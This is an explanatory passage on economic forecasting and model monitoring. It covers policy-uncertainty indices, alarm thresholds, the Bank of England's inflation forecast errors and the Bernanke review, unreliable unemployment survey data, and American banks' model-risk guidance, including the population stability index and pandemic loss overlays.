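Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis published the best-known of these, the economic policy uncertainty index, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). The American version uses ten large newspapers, and the newspaper part of the calculation has four steps:

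1. The computer finds articles that contain a word from each of three groups: "economic" or "economy"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House".
2. It divides their number by the number of all articles in the same newspaper that month, because newspapers grow and shrink.
3. It divides each newspaper's series by that newspaper's standard deviation over a base period, so that a paper with very variable coverage doesn't dominate.
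4. It averages the ten newspapers and rescales the result so that the base period averages 100.

Suppose a newspaper prints 8,000 articles in a month and 80 of them match, which is 1 per cent. If the standard deviation of the paper's share is 0.5 per cent, its score is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2.0. If the ten papers average 1.8 that month and averaged 1.2 in the base period, the index is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 × 100, or 150.

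Baker, Bloom and Davis had people read about 12,000 articles to check the computer's choices. They then picked the policy terms that produced the fewest errors, counting both articles wrongly included and articles wrongly left out. A quarterly index based on the readers' choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's.

Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve built the trade policy uncertainty index in 2020. They count articles in seven newspapers that mention uncertainty together with trade policy terms such as "tariff" or "import duty". A reading of 100 means that 1 per cent of all articles do so, and a reading of 500 means that one in twenty do.

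Caldara and Iacoviello's geopolitical risk index (2022) is based on ten newspapers from the United States, Britain and Canada. A computer searches them for words about war, terrorism or nuclear weapons close to words such as "threat" or "outbreak". The index can separate threats from events that have happened, which helps forecasters because a threat may leave time to act.

### What the indices showed, and what they can't show

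In October 2025 the IMF reported that trade policy uncertainty was still high because countries had no clear and lasting agreements. By April 2026 it had fallen from its 2025 peaks but was still historically high. The IMF also used the geopolitical index to show that tensions had risen markedly in every region in recent years, even before war began in the Middle East at the end of February.

The IMF cites a study estimating that a one-standard-deviation rise in economic policy uncertainty cuts investment by 2 per cent, with the largest effect after about two years. Estimates for trade policy uncertainty range from 0.7 to 2 per cent, and the effect peaks within the first few quarters. A machine maker that sells $100 million a year to investing companies might therefore lower its forecast by $1 million or $2 million. The delay varies, however. In Britain, uncertainty rose sharply before the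 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but business investment didn't begin to fall steadily until 2018.

The indices don't show the direction of an effect. When companies feared tariffs in early 2025, they imported more, so an analyst who had cut her forecast of American imports because the index was rising would have been badly wrong. In an economic model, the IMF found that uncertainty about tariffs first raised imports and output, as companies bought early, and later reduced both.

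The indices also measure newspapers' attention, which can differ from the probability of an event. An article headed "Ruling ends uncertainty for importers" counts the same as one that predicts chaos, and editors can lose interest in a danger that hasn't gone away. The indices also cover the whole economy, so an importer of children's coats can't tell from them whether the next tariff will fall on coats or on steel. The importer has to read government notices to find that out.

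### Setting a trigger: hits, misses and false alarms

Like any indicator, an index needs a threshold for triggering a warning. Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart developed a method for choosing one in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). Using data on 20 countries from 1970 to 1995, they tested which of 15 monthly indicators had signalled a currency collapse in advance. They counted a signal each time an indicator crossed its threshold, and classed it as good if a crisis followed within 24 months and false otherwise.

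Suppose, using invented figures, that an American importer of children's coats has ten years of monthly data on the trade policy uncertainty index. In 20 of the 120 months, the tariff on coats rose within the next three months. The importer first tries an index threshold of 300.

| | Tariff rose within three months | Tariff did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Index above 300 | 12 (hits) | 6 (false alarms) |
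| Index at or below 300 | 8 (misses) | 94 |

Kaminsky and colleagues judged a threshold by its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet months with a false alarm ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a hit

Here the ratio is (6 ÷ 100) ÷ (12 ÷ 20), or 0.06 ÷ 0.6 = 0.10. A lower ratio is better. At a ratio of 1, the alarm is as likely to go off in a quiet month as before a tariff rise, so it is uninformative. In their study, the best indicator was a currency that had become unusually expensive after adjusting for prices, with a ratio of 0.19. Import growth scored 1.16, so its alarm was more likely to go off in a quiet month than before the event it was meant to predict.

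They tried a range of thresholds for each indicator and kept the one with the lowest ratio. To make countries comparable, they set the threshold as a percentile of each country's history instead of a fixed value. The table shows the same exercise for the coat importer. The last three columns give the total cost of false alarms and misses over the ten years, as a multiple of the cost of one false alarm.

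| Threshold | Hits, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 100 | Noise-to-signal ratio | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 19 | 40 | 0.42 | 41 | 45 | **50** |
| 200 | 16 | 16 | 0.20 | 20 | **36** | 56 |
| 300 | 12 | 6 | **0.10** | **14** | 46 | 86 |
| 500 | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 18 | 78 | 153 |

The ratio is lowest at 300, which is also the cheapest threshold if a miss costs no more than a false alarm. But a miss costs this importer five times as much. It brings in $600,000 of coats a season, so a tariff rise of 10 points would cost it $60,000. Shipping early costs $10,000 in freight and storage, which is the cost of a false alarm, while a miss costs $50,000 more than a hit. The best threshold is therefore 200, although the alarm will then be wrong half the time.

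The importer can find the switching points by comparing neighbouring rows. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 200 gains four hits and adds ten false alarms, so it is worthwhile when a miss costs more than 2.5 times (10 ÷ 4) as much as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 150 gains three more hits but adds 24 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than eight times as much.

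The noise-to-signal ratio leaves out these costs, and it can favour a threshold so high that the alarm hardly ever goes off. An indicator that signalled once in ten years and was right would have a perfect ratio of zero, even though it missed the other 19 months. In 2011, Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken of the European Central Bank dealt with this by adding the miss rate and the false alarm rate, each weighted by how much the policymaker dislikes it.

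The right threshold also depends on the response, so one index can have two triggers. Asking the factory whether it could ship early takes little effort, so the importer could do that whenever the index passes 150 and pay for early shipment only above 200. In early 2025, American importers went straight to paying for early shipment. Gold and pharmaceuticals made up most of the rush, and the government later exempted many of these goods from the new tariffs. Much of the early buying was therefore a response to a false alarm.

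The importer's 20 months before a tariff rise may belong to only four or five episodes, so it should be wary of treating them as 20 separate cases. If the index stays above 300 for most of a year, a single political event produces many hits, but the alarm adds little after the first month. Counting each episode once gives a fairer test, though it leaves few cases. The threshold will also look better on the years used to choose it than on later ones, so the importer should set it using the first seven years and check it on the last three.

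Some political changes have dates set in advance, and forecasters need a calendar rather than an index to track them. In April 2026 it was public knowledge that the Section 122 tariffs would reach their 150-day limit in July, when the United States, Mexico and Canada were also due to review their trade agreement. Many of the other deals that gave countries lower American tariffs expire by the end of 2026. An importer can add each date to its table of assumptions and review the assumption early enough to change its next order.

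## The whole economy: the Bank of England's forecasts after 2021

Like the IMF, the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, assumes that governments will keep to the policies they have announced. It bases its assumptions about future interest rates and energy prices mostly on prices in financial markets. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the main interest rate, Bank Rate, to keep inflation at 2 per cent. A change in the rate has its largest effect on inflation over the next year or two, so the committee has to act on a forecast.

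### The forecast of February 2022

Inflation reached 5.4 per cent in December 2021. In its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2022), the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at about 7.25 per cent in April and return almost to 2 per cent within two years. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October. The table compares the forecast with official figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

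| January to March of | Forecast made in February 2022 | Actual inflation | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.7% | 6.2% | +0.5 |
| 2023 | 5.2% | 10.2% | +5.0 |
| 2024 | 2.1% | 3.5% | +1.4 |
| 2025 | 1.6% | 2.8% | +1.2 |

Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks after the Bank published the forecast. Wholesale gas already cost almost 400 per cent more than at the end of 2020, and the committee assumed that energy prices would follow the futures markets for six months and then stay constant. It knew that rising geopolitical tension could push them higher. But in the alternative energy scenario it published, prices fell, which would have left inflation about 0.75 percentage points below target in two and three years' time. Inflation turned out higher than the central forecast.

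Inflation was 7.0 per cent in March 2022, about a point above the forecast, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2022) for May. By August the Bank's committee was forecasting just over 13 per cent for the end of the year. By convention, its forecast excluded any help with energy bills that the government had not yet announced, although most people expected some. The government then capped bills, and inflation peaked about two points below the forecast.

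### How much of the miss came from energy

The Bank's largest error was in its forecast of August 2021, six months before the one in the table. That forecast implied inflation of 2.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, but the actual figure was 10.8 per cent. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) explains how staff broke down the error of 8.2 points. They replaced the assumed energy prices in a model with the actual ones, ran it again and measured how much the forecast changed.

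The coat chain could do the same. Suppose it forecast sales of 2,060 coats at £60, then had to charge £66 and sold 1,700. Its formula gives about 1,790 coats at £66. The higher price therefore explains about 270 of the 360 missing sales, and the analyst has to find another cause for the other 90 or so.

| Source of the Bank's error | Points of inflation |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 |
| Other countries' export prices, with their usual effect on British prices | Almost 1 |
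| Extra effect of those export prices in this episode | About 2 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About 1 |

Energy therefore explains about half of the forecast error. The Bank must have missed less of the energy shock in February 2022, because by then it knew about the first jump in gas prices and expected household energy bills to rise by nearly 50 per cent in April.

The third row is the most useful for improving the model because, unlike the first two, it reflects a flaw in the model rather than a wrong assumption about outside prices. British firms passed on higher import costs faster and more fully than the Bank's models allowed, perhaps because nearly all their competitors faced the same costs. Staff estimated the 2 points by studying goods prices afterwards, so the figure is less certain than the others. The energy estimate also relies on hindsight, because it comes from a model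 that the Bank revised after the surge.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, thinks it unfair to judge a forecast by information that nobody had when it was made (*Central reservations*, 2026). This defence works for the price of gas, but much less well for the effect of wholesale energy prices on household bills. Breedon (2025), in *UK Inflation*, points out that this effect should be fairly predictable, especially since the regulator Ofgem sets a price cap by a published method. Yet the Bank's typical error six months ahead tripled in the 2020s, from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

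### Other central banks made similar errors

In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks. The table gives the root mean squared error of inflation forecasts made a year ahead. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

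| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Euro area | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| **Bank of England** | **0.64** | **4.60** |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

Private forecasters of British inflation did no better, with an average error of 4.67 in the later period. The two countries with the smallest errors, Canada and Norway, export gas, which supports Bernanke's view that global shocks mattered more than anything particular to the Bank. But forecasters who use similar models also make similar mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were sound.

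The Bank has also compared its forecasts with simple alternatives. Between 2015 and 2025, a formula that used only past inflation had errors about 20 per cent larger than the Bank's one year ahead and about the same size two and three years ahead. Coroneo (2025) also found, in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks.

### A forecast that returns to an old average

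Energy doesn't explain why the forecasts went on being too low after the peak. The two-year forecasts that the Bank had made since August 2021 were on average nearly 2 points below actual inflation, and energy prices after 2022 fell faster than it had assumed, which should have made them too high. A structural break can cause this kind of error, as a small invented model shows:

forecast for next year = inflation this year + 0.5 × (2 − inflation this year)

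The model assumes that inflation moves halfway back to its average of 2 per cent each year. Economists call this equilibrium correction. Now suppose that the true average rises to 4 per cent, perhaps because workers have begun to insist on pay rises that match prices. Inflation then moves halfway towards 4 each year, while the model goes on using 2:

forecast error = 0.5 × (new average − old average) = 0.5 × (4 − 2) = +1

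This year's inflation drops out of the calculation, so the error in the forecast for next year is always +1 point, however high inflation already is. New data reduce the error only if the analyst uses them to re-estimate the average. The error also grows the further ahead the model forecasts. Once inflation has settled at 4 per cent, the model forecasts 3, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent for the next three years, so it misses by 1, 1.5 and 1.75 points. The Bank's forecasts after 2021 also fell further short at longer horizons.

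In 1998, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explained this kind of failure and studied two ways to correct it. Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast, which would have helped Google Flu Trends. Differencing, in its simplest form, predicts that inflation will stay at its current rate. The coat chain could also use differencing after a rival opened.

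| Year after the break | Actual inflation | Original model | Error | Intercept correction | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.50 | +1.00 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.00 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.75 | +1.00 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.50 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.88 | +1.00 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.75 | +0.13 |

Both repairs get the first year after a change wrong and then recover, but they make forecasts less accurate when nothing has changed. Suppose random events push inflation up or down each year with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about the size of the Bank's one-year errors before the pandemic. Intercept correction then carries each random event into the next forecast as if it were permanent.

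| Method | Typical error with no break | Typical error once inflation has settled around 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Intercept correction | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No-change forecast | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In normal times, intercept correction makes errors 41 per cent larger and the no-change forecast makes them 15 per cent larger. In this model, intercept correction is worthwhile when the lasting error, here 1 point, is larger than the usual random error. A temporary shock is the worst case for intercept correction, as the short boom in house prices was for Zillow.

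That was the difficulty in 2022, when the energy price shock was temporary but wage-setting may have changed for longer. An analyst who added the whole 8-point error to the next forecast would have been badly wrong, but adding nothing was also wrong for about three years.

A tracking signal could have shown the committee that its errors were all on one side, but not how much to add to its forecasts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that a run of large and growing errors with the same sign contains enough information to estimate the new trend. They attribute some of the Bank's failures to unpredictable shocks and others to slow reactions.

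The repairs have worked well on another British series, productivity growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official economic forecasts, overpredicted this growth for about a decade because it kept expecting a return to the old rate. According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, by Hendry and his Oxford colleague John Muellbauer, a smoothed version of this kind of repair would have cut the error of a model like the OBR's by 75 per cent over the decade from 2010. But the method suits cases like this one, where growth had fallen and stayed low.

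### What Bernanke found

The Bank's main model, COMPASS, had the same pull towards the past. It assumes that people always expect inflation of 2 per cent in the long run, so its forecasts eventually return to 2 per cent. Bernanke found that they tended to do so too quickly. A central bank has some reason to build a model this way, because it can raise interest rates until inflation returns. But the assumption also means that the model can't show a change in what people expect in the long run.

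COMPASS also included only 18 measured variables and had no detailed account of banks or energy. Staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of interest rates, one of the main things the committee needs to know, and relied on other models instead. They used COMPASS mostly to add up those models' results consistently.

Bernanke called the poor state of the Bank's forecasting tools the most serious problem he found. Staff had to copy results from one model to another by hand, and some of the software was out of date. Preparing the quarterly forecasts often left them no time to test the models or re-estimate them on new data. In 2012, a year after COMPASS came into use, an earlier reviewer had called the forecasting process and its tools "sound" in the Bank of England's *Review of the Monetary Policy*.

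Staff and committee members corrected the models by judgement, in effect applying overlays. They started each forecast from the previous one and usually added each round's judgements to those of earlier rounds. Bernanke thought this was sensible most of the time, but he warned that a model that always needs adjusting may be a bad model, and that small changes every quarter can delay a large one.

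Committee members believed that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models allowed, so they raised the forecasts for both inflation and wages. The Bank later found that these judgements had reduced its forecast errors on average. The Bank's version of a model that Bernanke built with the economist Olivier Blanchard suggests that such effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

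Five of Bernanke's twelve recommendations would help the Bank notice a structural change:

| Recommendation | How it would help |
|---|---|
| 2. Test, re-estimate and modify the models regularly | Staff would see relationships drift |
| 3. Replace COMPASS or rebuild it thoroughly | The new model would be easier to change |
| 4. Include realistic wages, energy and supply, and stop assuming that people always expect 2 per cent | The forecast could show inflation staying high |
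| 5. Trace large errors to their sources and discuss them with the committee | Staff would have to ask whether a judgement was covering for a faulty model |
| 7. Run alternative scenarios | The committee would see what happens if one of its assumptions about the economy is wrong |

The fifth is the most direct, since it requires staff and committee members to meet regularly to consider whether the economy has changed enough to justify a new approach. The others deal with data software, staff careers, communication with the public and the pace of reform.

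### Did the review ask the right questions?

Hendry and Muellbauer agree with most of the recommendations but think Bernanke missed the main point about breaks. He criticised COMPASS for returning to 2 per cent too quickly. In their view any model that returns to a fixed average, including a better-maintained replacement for COMPASS, will fail after a shift. They think the review should have recommended forecasts that are robust to shifts. They also doubt the value of scenarios from a model that would change if the scenario happened.

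They complain that the Bank refused to test its model on the 1970s, when a war and an energy crisis also set off inflation. Such a test would at least have included large shocks, and it would have shown what had changed since, because energy's role in the British economy was about 50 per cent larger in 1973 than in 2022. Their preferred model, estimated on more than a century of data, captures the surge of 2022 well. But it overpredicted inflation in 2023, partly because it assumed that 80 per cent of price rises would feed into wages when the actual figure was 60 per cent. Estimating a model on a longer history therefore reduces the problem of changing behaviour but does not remove it.

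Tax Research UK's *Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank of England was doomed* (2024) is harsher. The blogger takes Bernanke's findings to mean that the Bank's systems suit normal times and that it discourages critical thinking, but concedes that Bernanke didn't put it that way. The first point fits the evidence about COMPASS. On the second, Bernanke listed safeguards against groupthink, such as the committee's outside members and their public votes. Under a test he proposed, groupthink probably isn't the cause if the Bank's errors come mostly from unpredictable events, but it may be if they come from faults that the Bank repeatedly fails to correct.

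### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve recommendations on the day Bernanke published them. It has since made changes of three kinds.

The Bank revised COMPASS instead of replacing it, and has used the new version, which treats energy more fully, since February 2025. It built a new model of other countries' export prices, which accounted for about 3 points of the 2022 error. In the models it uses to compare interest-rate policies, changes in the rate now affect the economy sooner. Staff also review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year.

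The forecast used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, but now a majority only has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. In 2025 the Bank twice published scenarios in which inflation persisted. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February still included a central projection, but in April, after war broke out in the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had left out the central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020.

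Taylor thinks the central forecast should remain, because scenarios can't show which outcome is most likely. A company planning next year's prices needs at least rough probabilities, and if the committee publishes three paths without them, the company has to estimate them itself.

The Bank has also begun to publish evaluations of its forecasts. Alongside the January 2026 evaluation, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) set out the method, and the Bank released the data and code so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

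One of the tests looks for relationships that a model has wrong. If inflation is 0.3 points above forecast whenever the forecast includes an extra point of wage growth, the model probably understates the effect of wages on prices by about 0.3. Kanngiesser's *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* applied the test to forecasts since 2011 and found that they had understated the effects of both wages and low unemployment on inflation. The Bank cautions that the results depend heavily on the years chosen and that a third factor could explain the pattern, but the test still helps staff decide which relationships to check first, which a list of errors doesn't.

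There is little evidence yet that the changes have improved the forecasts. In a retrospective test on 2015 to 2025, the revised COMPASS made errors about 10 per cent smaller than those in the published forecasts at two and three years ahead. The test used only the data available at each date, but the people who revised the model already knew about the surge. The Bank could check only the three-year forecasts made up to August 2022, well before any of the reforms.

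According to Taylor, the errors were again one-sided from February 2025 to February 2026, but in the opposite direction, as the committee repeatedly lowered its inflation forecast and raised its unemployment forecast. He blames two habits. Staff were still building each forecast on the last one, and they took future interest rates from market prices, which include a risk premium and so overstate the rates that investors expect. To keep inflation near 2 per cent despite such high rates, the forecast needed a recovery in spending that never came. Taylor thought interest rates in the forecast were too high, so he isn't neutral, but Bernanke had warned about both habits two years earlier.

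### When the unemployment figures failed

The committee also needs to know how many people are out of work, because employers who can't find staff tend to raise wages. Britain's official unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the ONS interviews households. In the early 2010s, about half of the households it approached took part, but by autumn 2023 fewer than one in five did.

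One problem with low response is that the results vary more by chance. If 4 per cent of workers are unemployed, a random sample of 60,000 people will usually give a figure within 0.16 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 20,000 within 0.28. The committee had been reacting to changes of a few tenths of a point.

The other problem is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40 of 1,000 workers are unemployed. If a fifth of those with jobs answer but only a tenth of those without, the survey reaches 192 employed people and 4 unemployed ones, giving an unemployment rate of about 2 per cent instead of 4. Interviewing more people in the same way won't fix this. The ONS adjusts its results for age, sex and region, but this corrects the error only if the people who answer are as likely to be unemployed as people of the same age, sex and region who don't.

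The problem became obvious in October 2023, when the ONS postponed the survey's results because too few people had responded. It filled the gap with estimates based on payroll tax records and claims for unemployment benefits. Bernanke's team, which was comparing unemployment forecasts at the time, had to use the Bank's internal estimate for the third quarter. The response rate was public and had been falling for years, so the Bank could have monitored it as an indicator and set a trigger for switching to other sources.

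The Bank then gave more weight to other measures, and its staff combined several of them into an estimate of underlying employment growth.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax records | Cover nearly all employees | Leave out the self-employed; early figures change |
| Surveys of employers and recruiters | Quick, and independent of the ONS | Show whether hiring is rising or falling, but not the unemployment rate |
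| Job vacancies | Show demand for workers | Can fall without anyone losing a job |
| Reports from the Bank's regional agents | Explain why firms are hiring or not | Hard to turn into a number |

None of these measures replaces the survey, because payroll and benefit records omit people who are neither employed nor claiming benefits. But the measures have different sources of error, so when they all move together, the committee can be fairly confident that the labour market has changed.

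Poor data also make forecasts harder to judge. The Bank has overpredicted unemployment on average since 2015, but some of that error may come from mistakes in the survey. Revisions to other figures have a similar effect. Since August 2021, the Bank's forecasts of GDP growth in the current quarter have typically missed the first official estimates by 0.5 percentage points. They missed the latest estimates, which the ONS had revised by unusually large amounts, by 1.4 points.

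The ONS resumed publishing the survey in February 2024, after adjusting its results to newer population figures. It has been recruiting more households and developing a mainly online replacement. In January 2026 the Bank still described the labour market figures as more volatile and uncertain because of the small samples, and said the ONS was working on the problem.

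## Banks: the American guidance on monitoring models, 2011 to 2026

A large commercial bank has hundreds of models to keep up to date, many more than the Bank of England has. Default models, which estimate the chance that a borrower will stop repaying, are among the most important. A model might give a teacher with $5,000 of card debt a 2 per cent chance of default because about 2 in 100 similar borrowers defaulted in the years its builders studied. The bank uses the figure to decide whether to lend, what interest rate to charge and how much to set aside for losses.

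Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how badly loans and investments could fail together, as a columnist recalls in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with joint guidance on managing models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three regulators replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2.

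### What the regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered models that give wrong results and also sound models that people misuse, for example by applying a mortgage model to car loans. It told banks to check whether changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, or market conditions" called for adjusting, redeveloping or replacing a model. For a model of defaults on car loans, the five kinds of change might look like this:

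| Change in | Example |
|---|---|
| Products | The bank starts offering seven-year loans as well as five-year ones |
| Exposures | Its car lending grows from $1 billion to $4 billion |
| Activities | It begins buying loans that car dealers have made |
| Clients | More of its borrowers are under 25 |
| Market conditions | Used cars lose value, so a repossessed car repays less of the debt |

Most of these changes begin inside the bank, where outside scanning would miss them, so the lending department has to tell whoever looks after the model. The OCC (2011) warned that if credit models take too long to reflect new lending standards, a bank can make costly decisions before the model's results visibly get worse.

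The regulators also asked banks to review every model at least once a year. This review could simply confirm earlier work, though bankers often describe it as a yearly validation, meaning a full independent test. The full test was due "at some fixed interval", which each bank chose.

Validation was mainly a job for people who had not built the model and had no stake in the result. The OCC's reason for not leaving it to the model's users was that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on new loans will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but probably not about one that accepts too many.

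### Monitoring in practice

Monitoring begins with an inventory of the bank's models. The OCC wanted the inventory to record each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned tests, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. The last entry is in effect an expiry date, which few forecasters outside banking give their models.

The bank then compares forecasts with outcomes and sets a threshold for acceptable error. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would be between about 173 and 227 in 95 years out of 100, and 260 would be a reason to investigate. But people in the same town often lose their jobs at the same time, so the real range is wider. The bank has to balance false alarms against misses when it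 chooses the threshold, as the coat importer does.

A bank can't finish testing a one-year forecast of defaults until the year is over, so the OCC also recommended "early warning" measures. A lender might count the new borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. Without waiting, it can also run a second model on the same customers and investigate where the two disagree, although both may share the same mistake.

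A bank can also record whether its overlays help. Suppose a model predicts $50 million of losses in a region where a refinery has just announced its closure. The prediction doesn't account for the closure, so the bank adds an overlay of $8 million. If losses turn out to be $57 million, the overlay has cut the error from $7 million to $1 million. The OCC asked banks to keep a similar record for overrides, in which staff ignore or alter a model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. Thirteen years later, Bernanke made much the same point about the Bank of England's adjustments.

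### The population stability index

Banks can detect one kind of change on the day customers apply, long before any of them default. The population stability index (PSI) compares the mix of today's customers with the mix on which the bank built its model. Analysts divide customers into bands, usually by credit score, a number that summarises how reliably a person has repaid debts. Then they calculate

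PSI = sum over all bands of (share today − share then) × ln(share today ÷ share then)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise. By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change that deserves investigation, and above 0.25 a large one that may call for a new model. Some banks use 0.20 as the upper limit.

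An invented lender has these customers:

| Credit score | Share when the bank built the model | Share today | Difference | ln(today ÷ then) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | +0.693 | 0.069 |
| 600 to 679 | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| 680 to 739 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| 740 and above | 40% | 25% | −0.15 | −0.470 | 0.071 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.19** |

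A PSI of 0.19 is high enough to warrant an investigation. The index measures the size of the change but not its direction, so it would still be 0.19 if customers had moved from the second mix to the first and become safer.

It also doesn't show whether the model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 10, 5, 2 and 0.5 per cent for the four bands, from lowest to highest. For the original mix of customers, that gives an overall predicted rate of 2.8 per cent. The table compares two things that could happen next.

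| What happens | PSI | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix changes as above, and each band behaves as before | 0.19 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| The mix stays the same, and every band defaults twice as often | 0 | 2.8% | 5.6% |

In the first case the index raises an alarm, but the model is still exactly right because it takes account of each customer's score. In the second, the bank loses twice as much as it expected and the index stays at zero. An economist would call the second case a structural break, which the PSI can't detect because its formula doesn't use data on who repaid.

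The cut-offs also do not vary with the number of customers. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ number of new customers. With ten bands and 100 new customers, that is 0.09, almost enough for an investigation. With 10,000 it is 0.0009. A small lender should therefore use fewer bands or wait until it has more applications.

### The test of 2020

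The pandemic produced the second case on a national scale, except that borrowers repaid more reliably than the models predicted. The American unemployment rate rose from 3.5 per cent in February 2020 to 14.7 per cent in April, the highest since the 1930s. Default models commonly use unemployment to predict losses, because people without a wage fall behind on their debts. The table compares yearly average unemployment (Bureau of Labor Statistics) with the share of credit card lending that banks wrote off (rounded from Federal Reserve data).

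| Year | Unemployment | Card lending written off |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.6% | About 4% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | About 9% |
| 2019 | 3.7% | About 3.7% |
| 2020 | 8.1% | About 3.5% |
| 2021 | 5.3% | About 2% |

Between 2007 and 2010, losses rose by about one point for each one-point rise in unemployment. An analyst who applied that rule to 2020 would have forecast losses of about 8 per cent. Actual losses were less than half that, and they fell again in 2021, when the delayed effect of unemployment should have appeared.

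The link broke because the government replaced the lost wages. The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 gave most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefit until the end of July. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that more than two-thirds of eligible unemployed workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The law also let people with federally backed mortgages postpone payments, and lenders that agreed to a pause generally had to report the borrower as up to date.

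The PSI would have been close to zero. The average American FICO credit score rose from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020, partly because postponed payments did not count as missed. Scores vary by roughly 100 points from person to person, so a seven-point shift gives a PSI of about 0.005, a twentieth of the lowest cut-off. A yearly review would not have helped either, unless it fell in April. The most useful signal was the law. A bank that had listed "people who lose their jobs lose most of their income" among its model's assumptions could have seen that assumption fail on 27 March.

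American banks set aside about $115 billion for loan losses in the first half of 2020, more than four times as much as in the first half of 2019, according to the FDIC's quarterly figures. In the first half of 2021 they took back $25 billion. In January 2020 the largest banks had begun using a new accounting rule that required them to record a loan's expected lifetime losses upfront, so a forecast of higher unemployment immediately reduced their profits.

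Overlays are harder to judge than models, because American banks seldom published them separately. An overlay that lowered the modelled losses to account for government support moved them in the right direction. Others were too cautious. Lloyds, a British bank, charged about £4.2 billion against its profits for expected losses in 2020 and took back £1.2 billion in 2021. It had also added £400 million by judgement in case the pandemic got worse, and still held that sum at the end of 2021. Caution was defensible at the time, because a bank can fail if it sets aside too little, whereas setting aside too much lowers its reported profit for a year or two.

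Supervisors had the same trouble as the banks. The Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its 2020 scenario, written before the pandemic, had unemployment peaking at 10 per cent. In June it added three harsher scenarios, with peaks between 15.6 and 19.5 per cent. These implied loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion at the largest banks over nine quarters. All American banks together wrote off roughly $80 billion in 2020 and 2021. The scenarios were meant to be severe, and they also left out the stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits. The Federal Reserve suspended share buybacks at the largest banks and capped their dividends, and did not fully lift the restrictions until mid-2021.

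The episode led supervisors and accountants to accept overlays, with conditions. In March 2020 the International Accounting Standards Board said banks would need to consider them where models couldn't reflect the pandemic. British supervisors went further in 2023 and included adjustments to model results among their five principles for managing models. The principles took effect in May 2024, and the supervisors expect banks to document each adjustment and have it approved. In 2024 the European Central Bank's supervisors urged banks to tie each adjustment to a particular risk instead of adding a lump sum to the total.

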